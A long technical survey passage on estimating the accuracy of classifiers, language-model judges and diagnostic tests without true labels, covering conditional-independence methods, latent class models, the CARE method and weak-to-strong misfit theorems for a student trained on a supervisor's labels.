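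The agreement rates give no reason to prefer this criterion to any other. Platanios and colleagues mention minimising the squares of all the error rates instead, which would give the most optimistic solution. In the example, that gives 0.12 for the student and supervisor and 0.26 for V. They also tried maximum likelihood, searching for the error rates that make the observed answers most probable. With eight classifiers on the brain data, it was off by 32 points. They suspect that the search got stuck. A more basic problem is that all solutions that fit the agreement rates make the answers equally probable, so likelihood can't be used to choose between them.

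Preferring little dependence between errors is sensible for classifiers designed to use different evidence, but it is harder to justify for a student trained on its supervisor's labels, because that training gives us reason to expect shared errors.

### Conditional independence and its exact algebra

Most work on estimating accuracy without labels assumes conditional independence instead. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, trace the approach to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the accuracy of doctors reviewing patients' charts. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess at each patient's true class, for instance from the doctors' average answer. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each doctor gives each answer in each class, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates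 barely change. *Cohort Organized Learning* (2026) adapts this procedure to group unlabelled data. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, use the assumption to estimate a model's risk, or average loss.

For three predictors, the problem has an exact solution. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, obtains it from the shares of the eight possible voting patterns. We can derive it as follows:

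1. Let t_i be the rate at which predictor i answers yes on truly-yes cases minus the rate at which it does so on truly-no cases.
2. Let C_ij be the covariance between the answers of predictors i and j, coding yes as 1 and no as 0. Under conditional independence, C_ij = π(1 − π)t_i·t_j, where π is the share of truly-yes cases.
3. Subtract each predictor's average answer from its answer to each case, multiply the three results together, and let M be the average over all cases. Then M = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)t₁t₂t₃.
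4. Eliminating the t's gives π = ½[1 − M / √(M² + 4C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃)].
5. Once we know π, the covariances give each t_i, and each predictor's overall share of yes answers then gives its accuracy in each class.

The mirror world is again a second solution. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests excluding it by using outside knowledge, such as which answer is rarer.

The formula of Platanios and colleagues assumes that errors are independent over all cases. Corrada-Emmanuel calls it incorrect, but that objection holds only under conditional independence. Even then, the formula's estimate may be close to the true error rate. If we add a third such predictor to the earlier example, with error rates of 30% on truly-yes cases and 10% on truly-no cases, the formula gives 18.4% when the true rate is 20%.

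*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* tests the exact solution on the task of predicting whether people in US census records had jobs. Corrada-Emmanuel trained each neural network on separate records and features, which made the networks' errors nearly independent. The next table uses the published counts for three networks and 20,000 records, and also shows the results of treating the networks' majority vote as the answer key.

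| | True accuracy | Exact solution | Majority vote as the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Network 2 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| Network 3 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

So the method can be very accurate when somebody has designed the predictors to err independently.

The exact solution can also show that its assumption of conditional independence is false. Under that assumption, the product C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃ can't be negative. If it is, the estimated class share is an imaginary number or falls outside 0 to 1. This happened in one of Corrada-Emmanuel's tests on a standard dataset about people's incomes. With another three classifiers on the same dataset, the results looked plausible but were badly wrong. The solution estimated that 211 of 1,000 people belonged to a class that actually had 400, and that one classifier was 80% accurate on that class when it was actually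 56% accurate.

Corrada-Emmanuel shows that estimates are especially fragile near "blind spots", where one predictor's answers carry almost no information about the true class. Even a small correlation between the other two predictors can then cause a large error in the estimates.

The earlier example with shared errors can pass these checks. If half the cases are truly yes and every predictor errs equally often in both classes, the shares of the eight voting patterns exactly match those of three independent predictors with error rates of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.35. Dawid and Skene's assumption therefore fits the data perfectly even though the estimates are wrong.

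Corrada-Emmanuel also checks whether the estimates are rational numbers. On a finite test, every true accuracy is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational estimate proves that the errors weren't exactly independent. The estimate of 0.11 contains the square root of 0.6, so it would fail. But even predictors with no tendency to share errors will rarely have exactly uncorrelated errors in a finite sample. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's successful tests, the estimates were irrational but within 5 points of the truth. Corrada-Emmanuel considers this check interesting in theory but less practical than the others.

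### Listing every possible evaluation

The lists of possible evaluations described earlier don't assume independence. Before a predictor answers a ten-question yes/no test, there are 286 possible combinations of how many questions are truly yes and how many of each kind it gets right. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, the predictor answers yes four times and no six times. Between zero and four of the yes answers may be right, and between zero and six of the no answers, so 5 × 7 = 35 combinations remain. These still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

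Corrada-Emmanuel's check on graders works for any set of predictors. It raises an alarm if no possible answer key would let all of them meet a chosen standard, such as more than 50% accuracy both on questions whose correct answer is yes and on those whose correct answer is no. Correlated errors can't cause a false alarm because the check covers evaluations with every possible correlation.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj give an example with 100 questions, where one predictor answers yes to 60 and another to 20. If 60 questions are truly yes, the second predictor gets at most a third of them right and fails the standard. But if 30 are truly yes, both could pass, so there is no alarm. Checking every possible answer key shows that two predictors' yes totals must differ by at least half of the questions to trigger this version of the alarm. A student and supervisor that disagree on 20%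 of cases therefore can't trigger it, because their yes totals differ by at most 20% of the questions.

The alarm becomes more sensitive with a stricter standard, or if it uses each pair's answers to individual questions. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that two judges can have identical totals and yet never agree, which only their individual answers would show. But no version of the alarm can detect mistakes that the student has copied from its supervisor, because the two agree on them.

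### CARE and biases that judges share

Language models that judge other models' answers often share biases, such as a preference for long answers. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) treat such a bias as a confounder, a hidden factor other than quality that influences several judges' scores. They try to separate it from quality using the way the scores vary together.

They start with the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the matrix of covariances between judges. For normally distributed scores, its entry for two judges is zero if their scores are independent once we know all the other judges' scores. Hidden factors that affect many judges fill the matrix with non-zero entries, so Zhao and colleagues split it into two parts:

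precision matrix = sparse part − low-rank part

The sparse part is mostly zeros and represents direct links between particular judges. The low-rank part represents the influence of a few hidden factors, and its rank is at most the number of factors. The algorithm looks for two such parts that together fit the data, and it penalizes additional links and factors.

This split doesn't yet separate quality from the confounders, because different mixtures of the factors can produce the same low-rank part. One version of the method, CARE-SVD, assumes that the factors influence the judges in non-overlapping or otherwise perpendicular patterns and with different strengths. It then treats the strongest factor as quality.

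The other version, CARE-Tensor, extends the three-predictor approach. It uses the sparse part to divide the judges into three groups with no substantial links between them. If quality and the confounder each have two levels, there are four hidden states. Multiplying one judge's score from each group and averaging over all cases gives

average product = sum over the four states of (share of cases in the state × the three judges' average scores in it)

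The products for every choice of three judges are enough to recover the four shares and the average scores if the groups are independent within each state and the states affect scores in sufficiently different ways. Judges may share errors, but the hidden states must account for all the sharing between groups. The proof also assumes that the algorithm has found the right groups. In a simulation, the error in the recovered averages was more than ten times smaller when judges were grouped by their links than when they were grouped at random.

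Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with human judgements, using panels of models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of the six benchmarks with numerical scores. On average, its error was 17% lower than that of the judges' mean score and 13% lower than that of their majority vote. The largest improvement over majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers. However, the mean was also much better than the vote there, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the mean's.

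CARE-Tensor beat every earlier method on five of the other six benchmarks, which had two possible answers. On a comparison of summaries, it reached 81.4% accuracy, against 71.8% for the best alternative. CARE-SVD was less consistent and did worse than the simple mean on three of the six. The experiments also show that wrongly assuming independence can lower accuracy. When judges had to choose the better of two replies in the PKU-BETTER dataset, Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independence, was 55.1% accurate, against 72.6% for the simple mean and 77.9% for CARE-Tensor.

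To get these results, Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset and used its true labels to choose the penalties that worked best on it. Needing those labels is a modest requirement when people can judge the answers, but nobody could meet it for a task that people can't evaluate.

### Deciding which factor is quality

Even if we separate the factors perfectly, we still don't know which one is quality. CARE-SVD assumes that quality causes the strongest variation shared by the judges. Zhao and colleagues also suggest choosing the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings, or one that influences most judges about equally.

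Their evidence for the first rule is encouraging. They repeated the scoring experiments, treating each recovered factor in turn as quality, and the strongest factor always gave the lowest error. In another test, they added a judge that scored answers by their length. This judge had a weight of 0.74 on the second factor and only 0.10 on the first, while two human judges each had a weight of about 0.34 on the first.

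But a confounder can be the strongest factor. In a simulation where most of the judges' scores depended only on the confounder, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct groups and used labelled examples to identify the quality factor.

The supervisor's habits could easily be the strongest influence on a panel of models trained on its labels. Suppose three students learn the same habits and each departs from them on 10% of cases, independently of the others. Every pair agrees on 82% of cases, so the three-predictor formula gives each student an error rate of 10%, which is actually the rate at which it departs from the shared habits. If the habits are wrong on 30% of cases, and the students depart from them equally often whether the habits are right or wrong, each student's true error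 rate is 34%. Human ratings would correct this only if the raters didn't make the same mistakes.

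## Latent class models of diagnostic tests and the dependence problem

When medical researchers have no perfect reference, they often treat each person's disease status as a latent class, meaning a category that exists but that nobody observes. A latent class model predicts how often each pattern of test results should occur, given the share of people who are ill and each test's error rates. Researchers then look for the values that best reproduce the patterns in their data. If errors are conditionally independent, the model is

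share of people with a pattern = π × (product of the chances of those results in an ill person) + (1 − π) × (the same product for a healthy person)

The exact solution described above uses three predictors, the fewest that work in a single population. Two tests give only three free frequencies, too few to determine the five unknowns: the share of people who are ill and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

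### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates with only two tests by applying both to two populations with different rates of illness. Each population supplies three free frequencies, making six in total. There are also six unknowns, namely two error rates for each test and the share of ill people in each population. This count assumes that the tests err independently given disease status and that each test has the same error rates in both populations.

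Let R and T be the shares of people whom the reference and the new test mark as positive, and let t_W and t_S be each test's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. We can then solve for everything:

1. In each population, R = w₀ + πt_W and T = s₀ + πt_S.
2. Subtracting one population from the other removes the false-positive rates, so R₂ − R₁ = (π₂ − π₁)t_W and T₂ − T₁ = (π₂ − π₁)t_S.
3. As in the three-predictor solution, conditional independence makes the covariance between the two tests' results C = π(1 − π)t_S·t_W in each population.
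4. Dividing each population's C by (R₂ − R₁)(T₂ − T₁) gives π(1 − π)/(π₂ − π₁)². That makes two equations for the two unknown shares of ill people.
5. Those shares give t_W and t_S through step 2, and then the error rates through step 1.

The mirror world is a second solution as usual, and Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the reference is of some practical value. The method fails if illness is equally common in both populations, because step 4 then divides by zero. The two populations in *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a schistosomiasis test in African livestock, were meant to be slaughtered and live animals. Infection turned out to be about as common in both, so the researchers merged them and relied on outside information about the tests.

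Hui and Walter's example compares two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively. These rates are close to the estimates, although the order of the two tests is reversed, which sampling error could easily explain. Hui and Walter say that independence should be a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests, so they may share errors.

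### One unknown too many

Suppose the two tests tend to miss the same ill people, so their errors have a covariance c₁ among the ill. The model now has seven unknowns, but there are still only six frequencies to estimate them from. For each population, the hypothetical cases below produce identical data.

| | Independent errors | Dependent errors, c₁ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Share ill in population 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
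| Share ill in population 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New test's sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| New test's specificity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reference's sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reference's specificity | 1 | 1 |
| New test's accuracy minus the reference's, population 2 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

For example, the share of population 2 that tests positive on both is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.192 in the first world and 0.6 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.08) = 0.192 in the second. In both worlds, another 0.248 test positive only on the new test, 0.048 only on the reference, and 0.512 on neither. The new test is better at recognising ill people and the reference at recognising healthy ones, so in population 2 the reference is more accurate in the first world, where most people are healthy, and the new test is more accurate in the second, where most are ill.

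If we assume independence when the second world is the real one, the model fits the data perfectly but gives the wrong answer. In general, it overstates the new test's sensitivity by c₁/t_W and the reference's by c₁/t_S, and it understates the share of people who are ill. For a given c₁, the overstatement for each test is larger when the other test is less sensitive.

A third population adds three frequencies and only one unknown, but it doesn't make the unknowns identifiable when the tests may be dependent. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of COVID-19 tests, uses three populations and counts nine frequencies against seven unknowns under independence. Its model also includes two covariance terms, one for the ill and one for the healthy, which would bring the unknowns to nine. The counts then match, but every population is a mixture of the same two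 groups, so the third population's table must be a weighted combination of the first two tables. Its three frequencies therefore contain only one new piece of information, which is needed to estimate that population's share of ill people. The other two can show that a test's accuracy differs between populations, but they can't determine c₁. In the example, any number of further populations could fit both worlds, as long as the share of ill people in the second world is always one and a half times the share in the first.

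A model can be unidentifiable even if the data have at least as many degrees of freedom as the model has unknowns. Goodman showed this in 1974, but many researchers still believe otherwise, a mistake that Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) warn about in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*. The redundant equations for panels of classifiers were another example of this problem.

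If nearly everybody in one population is ill and nearly everybody in another is healthy, we can estimate the error rates almost directly from the test results, however strongly the tests' errors depend on each other. Hui and Walter tried this shortcut on the tuberculosis data, treating the Mantoux test as perfect, and got nearly the same error rates for the Tine test as from their full method.

One comparison also holds without independence, because Step 2 doesn't assume it. That step implies that t_S/t_W = (T₂ − T₁)/(R₂ − R₁), so the test whose share of positives changes more between the populations has the higher sum of sensitivity and specificity. This comparison uses the population a case comes from as the third judge. In the example, both shares rise by 12 percentage points, so the two sums are equal in either world.

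We could apply this to a student and supervisor with two batches of programs, one with more unsafe programs than the other. If half of all cases are unsafe, whichever has the higher sum of sensitivity and specificity is also more accurate. But each one's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both batches, and the batch with more unsafe programs could easily contain subtler flaws.

### Models that fit the data and disagree

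With more tests, researchers can include dependence in the model. One common way is a random effect, a hidden number for each person that affects several tests at once. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, write the chance that test j detects an infection in person i as

1 / (1 + e^−(α_j + βs_i))

where s_i varies between people according to a normal distribution. We can think of s_i as the severity of the infection: a severe one is easier for every test to detect. If β is zero, severity makes no difference and the errors are independent.

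The researcher still has to decide which tests the hidden number affects, whether it affects ill people, healthy people or both, and what shape its distribution has. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that a wrong choice can bias the estimated sensitivity, specificity and share of ill people. They also show that with only a few tests, comparing model fit may not reveal which choice is wrong. In one model, severity might vary smoothly, while in another, some infections are so obvious that no test misses them. Both models can predict nearly the same patterns of results but imply different accuracies. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on schistosomiasis tests, reports that telling two such forms of dependence apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests, and that few studies could realistically use ten.

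Data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, show how much this can matter. A hospital in Thailand gave 320 patients a bacterial culture and four blood tests that look for antibodies. Culture was positive in 119 of them. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* estimated that culture detects 60.2% of infections, using a model with dependence between the blood tests. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the data with several dependence structures, always assuming that culture gives no false positives:

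| Dependence between the blood tests | Culture's sensitivity | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53–69% |
| Among infected people | 60% | 52–69% |
| Among uninfected people | 74% | 59–97% |
| Among both | 67% | 57–79% |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. A sensitivity of 60% would mean that about 198 of the 320 patients were infected, and one of 74% would mean about 161. The model with dependence in both groups fitted best, but the two models with dependence in one group fitted nearly as well. Sixty patients tested negative on every test. The model with dependence among the infected predicted 50, the one with dependence among the uninfected predicted 62, and the one with both predicted 58.

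A French study of campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, gave clearer evidence about the dependence. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) compared five tests on stool samples from 623 patients: culture, a genetic test, and three tests that use antibodies to detect the bacterium's proteins. All five tests were positive for 41 patients. A model with independent errors predicted this result for 34 patients, one with dependence among all five tests predicted it for 42, and one with dependence only among the three antibody-based tests predicted it for 40. The last model had the best overall score by a clear margin.

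That model estimated culture's sensitivity at 82.1% and suggested that two of the rapid antibody-based tests detect over 97% of infections. Checks of its overall fit came close to rejecting the model but did not, while checks on individual pairs of diagnostic tests still found unexplained dependence in two pairs.

### How often the checks find the right dependence

Researchers can't verify these estimates on real patients without a perfect reference, so they simulate patients whose true status they know. Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 people taking five tests, modelled on the melioidosis study, and generated 1,000 datasets for each of four dependence structures. When the four blood tests were dependent among infected people but the model assumed independence, the 95% credible interval for culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8.3% of datasets. With the right structure,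 the interval contained it in 96.9%. Culture's errors were independent of the other tests' errors, so the wrong assumption about the blood tests had distorted the estimate for culture.

Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests among the ill even when it may be absent, because doing so reduced statistical efficiency by at most 2%. They also found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating culture as a perfect test.

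A common way to look for dependent tests is to fit the independence model, compare the predicted correlation between each pair of tests with the observed one, and add a dependence term where they differ. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, evaluated this method using four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 were dependent, and only among ill people. They varied the sample size, the accuracy of the tests, the share of ill people and the strength of the dependence, which gave 504 settings with 1,000 datasets each.

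The method flagged the dependent pair in 12.1% of datasets and flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 64.9%. More data made this worse. With 5,000 people, the method flagged the wrong pair in 80% of datasets and the right one in 17.3%. It flagged no pair in about a quarter of all datasets.

One of their settings shows why. All four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half the people are ill. Independent tests would agree on 82% of people, but dependence raises the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The independence model can fit this only by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests. To keep their agreement with tests 3 and 4 at 82%, it must then underestimate the accuracy of tests 3 and 4. It therefore predicts that tests 3 and 4 agree on 79% of people when they agree on 82%, so the misfit appears in that pair. The method worked as intended in some settings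 where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, but there the independence model's estimates were already about right.

Across all settings, the independence model overstated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Its credible intervals for those sensitivities contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, this fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value.

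### What the prior contributes

Most of these studies use Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researchers believe before they see the data. The researchers then update those beliefs according to how probable the data would be under each possibility. This always produces an estimate, even when there are more unknowns than equations, so it can hide that the data don't identify the answer.

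Every possible dataset is as probable in one of the two worlds in the table above as in the other, so somebody who starts out thinking the dependent world three times as likely as the independent one will still think so after testing a million people. More data narrow the possibilities to the worlds that fit, but the relative probabilities of those worlds come entirely from the prior.

Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, proposed this approach for cases with too few equations. They had results from two tests for Strongyloides, a parasitic worm, on 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal. A stool examination was positive for 24.7% and a blood test for 77.2%. Even assuming independence, they had to estimate five unknowns from three frequencies, so they asked experts for plausible ranges for each test's accuracy.

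| | 95% range before the data | 95% range after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refugees infected | 3–98% | 52–91% |
| Blood test's sensitivity | 63–92% | 80–95% |
| Blood test's specificity | 31–96% | 36–95% |

Joseph and colleagues learned a lot from the data about the share of people infected, but almost nothing about the blood test's specificity. They attribute this partly to the small number of uninfected people, about 39. A larger study could have fixed that, but some of the uncertainty would remain. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, note that even an infinite sample is sometimes not enough to estimate how common an illness is from one imperfect test.

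Joseph and colleagues also tried other priors. Widening the experts' ranges by 10 percentage points gave a range of 41–91% for the share infected, and narrowing them by 10 points gave 58–94%. They recommend reporting results for several priors if experts disagree. The bounds for medical tests described earlier don't require a model of dependence, but they don't show which values within the range are more likely.

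A prior can still be well founded. A stool examination is positive only if somebody sees the parasite under a microscope, so false positives should be rare. It is harder to justify a prior about how often two tests fail together, because that requires knowing about infections that both tests missed.

### When the dependence is known in advance

The best defence of latent class models is that researchers often know how their tests work. Asselineau and colleagues suspected dependence among the three antibody-based tests because all three detect campylobacter proteins, and a model with this dependence then fitted better than the alternatives they tried. Okkaoglu and colleagues likewise say that researchers should ideally use such knowledge to specify the dependence in advance.

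Biology can suggest in some detail how tests depend on each other. In visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, two tests depend on a patient's antibody level and two others on the number of circulating parasites, so we might expect dependence within each pair but not between the pairs. In childhood tuberculosis, a heavier infection makes a positive result more likely on three laboratory tests but may make one less likely on a skin test, so some of the dependence could be negative.

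Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, used these structures to simulate data. Models that allowed for dependence between the right pairs of tests were generally much less biased than the independence model, but even a correct model could need a lot of data. In the tuberculosis simulations, the correct model overstated culture's sensitivity by about 7 percentage points on average with 2,000 children, and by less with 5,000.

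They also tried including every possible pair, with priors that pull each dependence term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked about as well as knowing the right pairs when the dependence was only among ill people. When it was among both ill and healthy people, the computation often failed to converge, and with 5,000 people it converged in only 43% to 59% of datasets.

*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* defends independence as plausible for different laboratory methods of identifying a gene variant, and reports no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Independence is a reasonable assumption for methods that fail in unrelated ways, though the simulations show that a lack of visible misfit is weak support for it. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) points out that the exact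 estimates for three tests have no basis when independence fails. Knowing that a student learned from its supervisor's labels doesn't tell us how strongly their errors depend on each other.

The schistosomiasis paper also suggests solving the problem with a partial gold standard, meaning a trustworthy diagnosis for some of the people. A few such diagnoses can be very informative if they include people on whom the tests agree. In population 2 of the invented example, 51.2% of people test negative on both tests. About 6% of these people are ill if the errors are independent, but 37.5% are ill in the dependent world, so we would expect a random sample of 20 to include about one ill person in the first case and seven or eight in the second.

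## Assumptions about how the student learns

Most of the methods so far assume something about how the errors of different predictors are related. Since 2024, some machine-learning theory has instead made assumptions about which functions the student can represent and how it fits the labels. If these assumptions hold, disagreement with the supervisor is itself evidence that the student has outperformed it.

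### The misfit inequality

Much of this work builds on a theorem by Charikar and colleagues about numerical predictions. In what follows, "error" means the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit is the average squared difference between student and supervisor. The theorem has three premises:

- Among all the functions available to it, the student ends up with the one that has the smallest misfit.
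- This class of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. That is true if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The class contains the truth.

Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

There is no premise about the supervisor, which can make any mistakes at all.

If there are only two cases, equally common, each set of predictions is a point in the plane. Suppose the supervisor predicts 4 for the first case and 8 for the second, and the student can only give both cases the same number. The student's best fit to the supervisor is then 6 and 6, with a misfit of 4. If the truth is 3 in both cases, the supervisor's error is (1 + 25)/2 = 13 and the student's is 9, so the student is ahead by exactly the misfit. The student can also be ahead by more than the misfit. If it could not predict anything above 5, it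 would answer 5 and 5, with a misfit of 5 and an error of 4, which is 9 less than the supervisor's.

With f for the truth, the proof goes as follows:

1. Split the supervisor's mistake on each case into two parts, W − f = (W − S) + (S − f). Squaring and averaging gives: supervisor's error = misfit + student's error + 2 × average of (W − S)(S − f).
2. Move the student's predictions a fraction t of the way towards the truth. The new predictions are still in the class, because it is convex and contains the truth. Their misfit is the old misfit + 2t × average of (W − S)(S − f) + t² × student's error.
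3. The student already had the smallest possible misfit, so the two added terms can't sum to less than zero. For very small t the t² term is negligible, so the average of (W − S)(S − f) can't be negative.
4. Dropping that average from step 1 leaves the inequality.

Without the third premise, disagreement with the supervisor does not imply that the student has improved. Suppose the truth in the example is 4 and 8. The supervisor still predicts 4 and 8 and the student still answers 6 and 6, so the misfit is still 4, but the supervisor's error is now 0 and the student's is 4.

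It also matters that the set of answers available to the student is convex. Suppose the student could only answer 3 twice or 8 twice. It would answer 8 twice, because that is closer to the supervisor's labels. If the correct answer were 3 both times, the student's error would be 25 and the supervisor's 13, even though the student could have answered correctly.

The theorem doesn't apply to students that can only answer yes or no, because it assumes a convex class of functions, and the average of a yes and a no is neither. If every output is exactly 0 or 1, the misfit is the disagreement rate D, so the theorem would imply that the student is ahead of its supervisor by at least D. That is possible only if the student is right on every disagreement, as in world A.

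### When the misfit measures a loss

In practice, the student's class may contain only approximations of the true function, and the student trains on a finite number of cases. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds with extra terms added. One is of the order of √A, where A is the smallest error that any function in the class can reach. If A is 0.01, this term could be about 0.1, which may be larger than the misfit.

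They tested the relation on artificial tasks, where the gain was almost exactly the misfit, and on predicting properties of molecules. For one of these properties, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, they trained students on the labels of eight different supervisors. Each student's gain fell short of the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error still identified the best of the eight students, but this required knowing the supervisors' true errors.

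Another experiment is more worrying for anyone without true labels. It swapped the roles, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one. The misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy as closely as it had matched the gain before. The same thing happened with the original roles when both networks had seen little pre-training data, because the larger network had then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. So even when a student is bigger than its supervisor, the misfit may reflect a loss of accuracy instead of a gain.

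### Extending the result to classification

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of loss functions that obey a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This gives a result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the correct answer:

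student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL divergence of the student from the supervisor

The premises are the same, except that the student must minimise KL divergence with its two arguments in the opposite order from ordinary training. This version mainly penalises the student for assigning probability to labels that its supervisor gives almost none. Since real classes of classifiers are rarely convex, Mulgund and Pabbaraju also let the student average k classifiers built on the same representation, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows. In their experiments, about 100 classifiers were enough for the misfit to predict the gain well.

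Lower cross-entropy doesn't imply higher accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right in 80% of cases, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in those cases and 0.01 in the rest. Its cross-entropy is about 1.0. A student that is right in only 70% of cases, with corresponding probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, has a cross-entropy of about 0.35. The theorem could correctly show that this student improves on the supervisor's cross-entropy, even though the student makes 50% more mistakes.

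Without assumptions such as convexity, disagreement between student and supervisor limits how far apart their losses can be but doesn't show which is lower. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, prove that the losses differ by at most the order of the square root of the disagreement, in either direction. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) assumes neither convexity nor that the model class contains the true function, but its guarantee instead requires a leftover term to be small enough.

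### What the student did not absorb

Li and Cai derive an identity for the student's gain, which is the supervisor's error minus the student's. The gain equals an observable quantity, the average of W² minus the average of S², minus twice the average of f(W − S), which is the only unknown. W − S is the part of the supervisor's labels that the student did not absorb. In the plane example, the observable quantity is 40 − 36 = 4. If the truth is 3 and 3, the unknown average is zero and the gain is 4. If the truth is 4 and 8, the unknown average is 4 and the gain is −4. When the student makes a least-squares fit and can use any linear combination of its features, assuming that it can represent the truth amounts to setting the unknown average to zero.

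Li and Cai's two worlds, mentioned earlier for their opposite gains, show the same thing with richer data. Each case has three features, u, z and v, which are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Supervisor 1 predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z, with a misfit of 1.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
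| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

In the first world, the supervisor is exactly right about v, so the student discards correct information by ignoring it. In the second, the supervisor has the sign of v wrong, so ignoring v is an improvement. The gains are reversed for a second supervisor, which predicts −2u + z − v, so we also can't use unlabelled data to determine which supervisor to learn from.

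The premise doesn't have to hold exactly. Li and Cai derive a sharp range for the gain when we know only a limit on how far the truth lies outside the student's class. If the best function in the class has an error of at most A, the gain is between

misfit − 2√(A × misfit) and misfit + 2√(A × misfit)

A and the misfit are both 1 in the two worlds, so the gain can range from −1 to 3, with the two worlds at the extremes. If A were at most 0.1 and the misfit were still 1, the gain would be between 0.37 and 1.63, and the student would certainly be ahead. More generally, the student is ahead whenever the misfit is more than four times A. I find this form of the result the most usable because someone could estimate A by training the same student on true labels for a similar task. They would still have to assume that A is no larger on the task nobody can check.

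The student must also actually minimise its misfit with the supervisor. In an example from Li and Cai, a heavily regularised student can represent the truth but halves whatever it is taught. If the truth is 1, the student learns ½ from a perfect supervisor and so does worse than it, but learns 1 from a supervisor that answers 2 and so does better.

### Errors that leave no misfit

A student can filter out only those errors that it can't represent. For the least-squares student, Li and Cai prove that

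student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The student inherits in full any part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and the misfit does not reflect it. In the plane example, adding 10 to both of the supervisor's predictions raises the student's answers by 10 and leaves the misfit at 4. If the supervisor answers 6 and 6 when the truth is 3 and 3, the misfit is zero, but the student and supervisor both have an error of 9. Similarly, a capable language model can easily represent a rater's preference for long answers, so we should expect it to learn that preference.

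Even knowing the size of the supervisor's error isn't enough to tell whether the student has outperformed it. Li and Cai describe two sets of supervisors with the same average error of 5, split into components of 4 and 1, with A equal to 2. The student's error is 3 if it can represent only the smaller component, but 6 if it can represent only the larger one.

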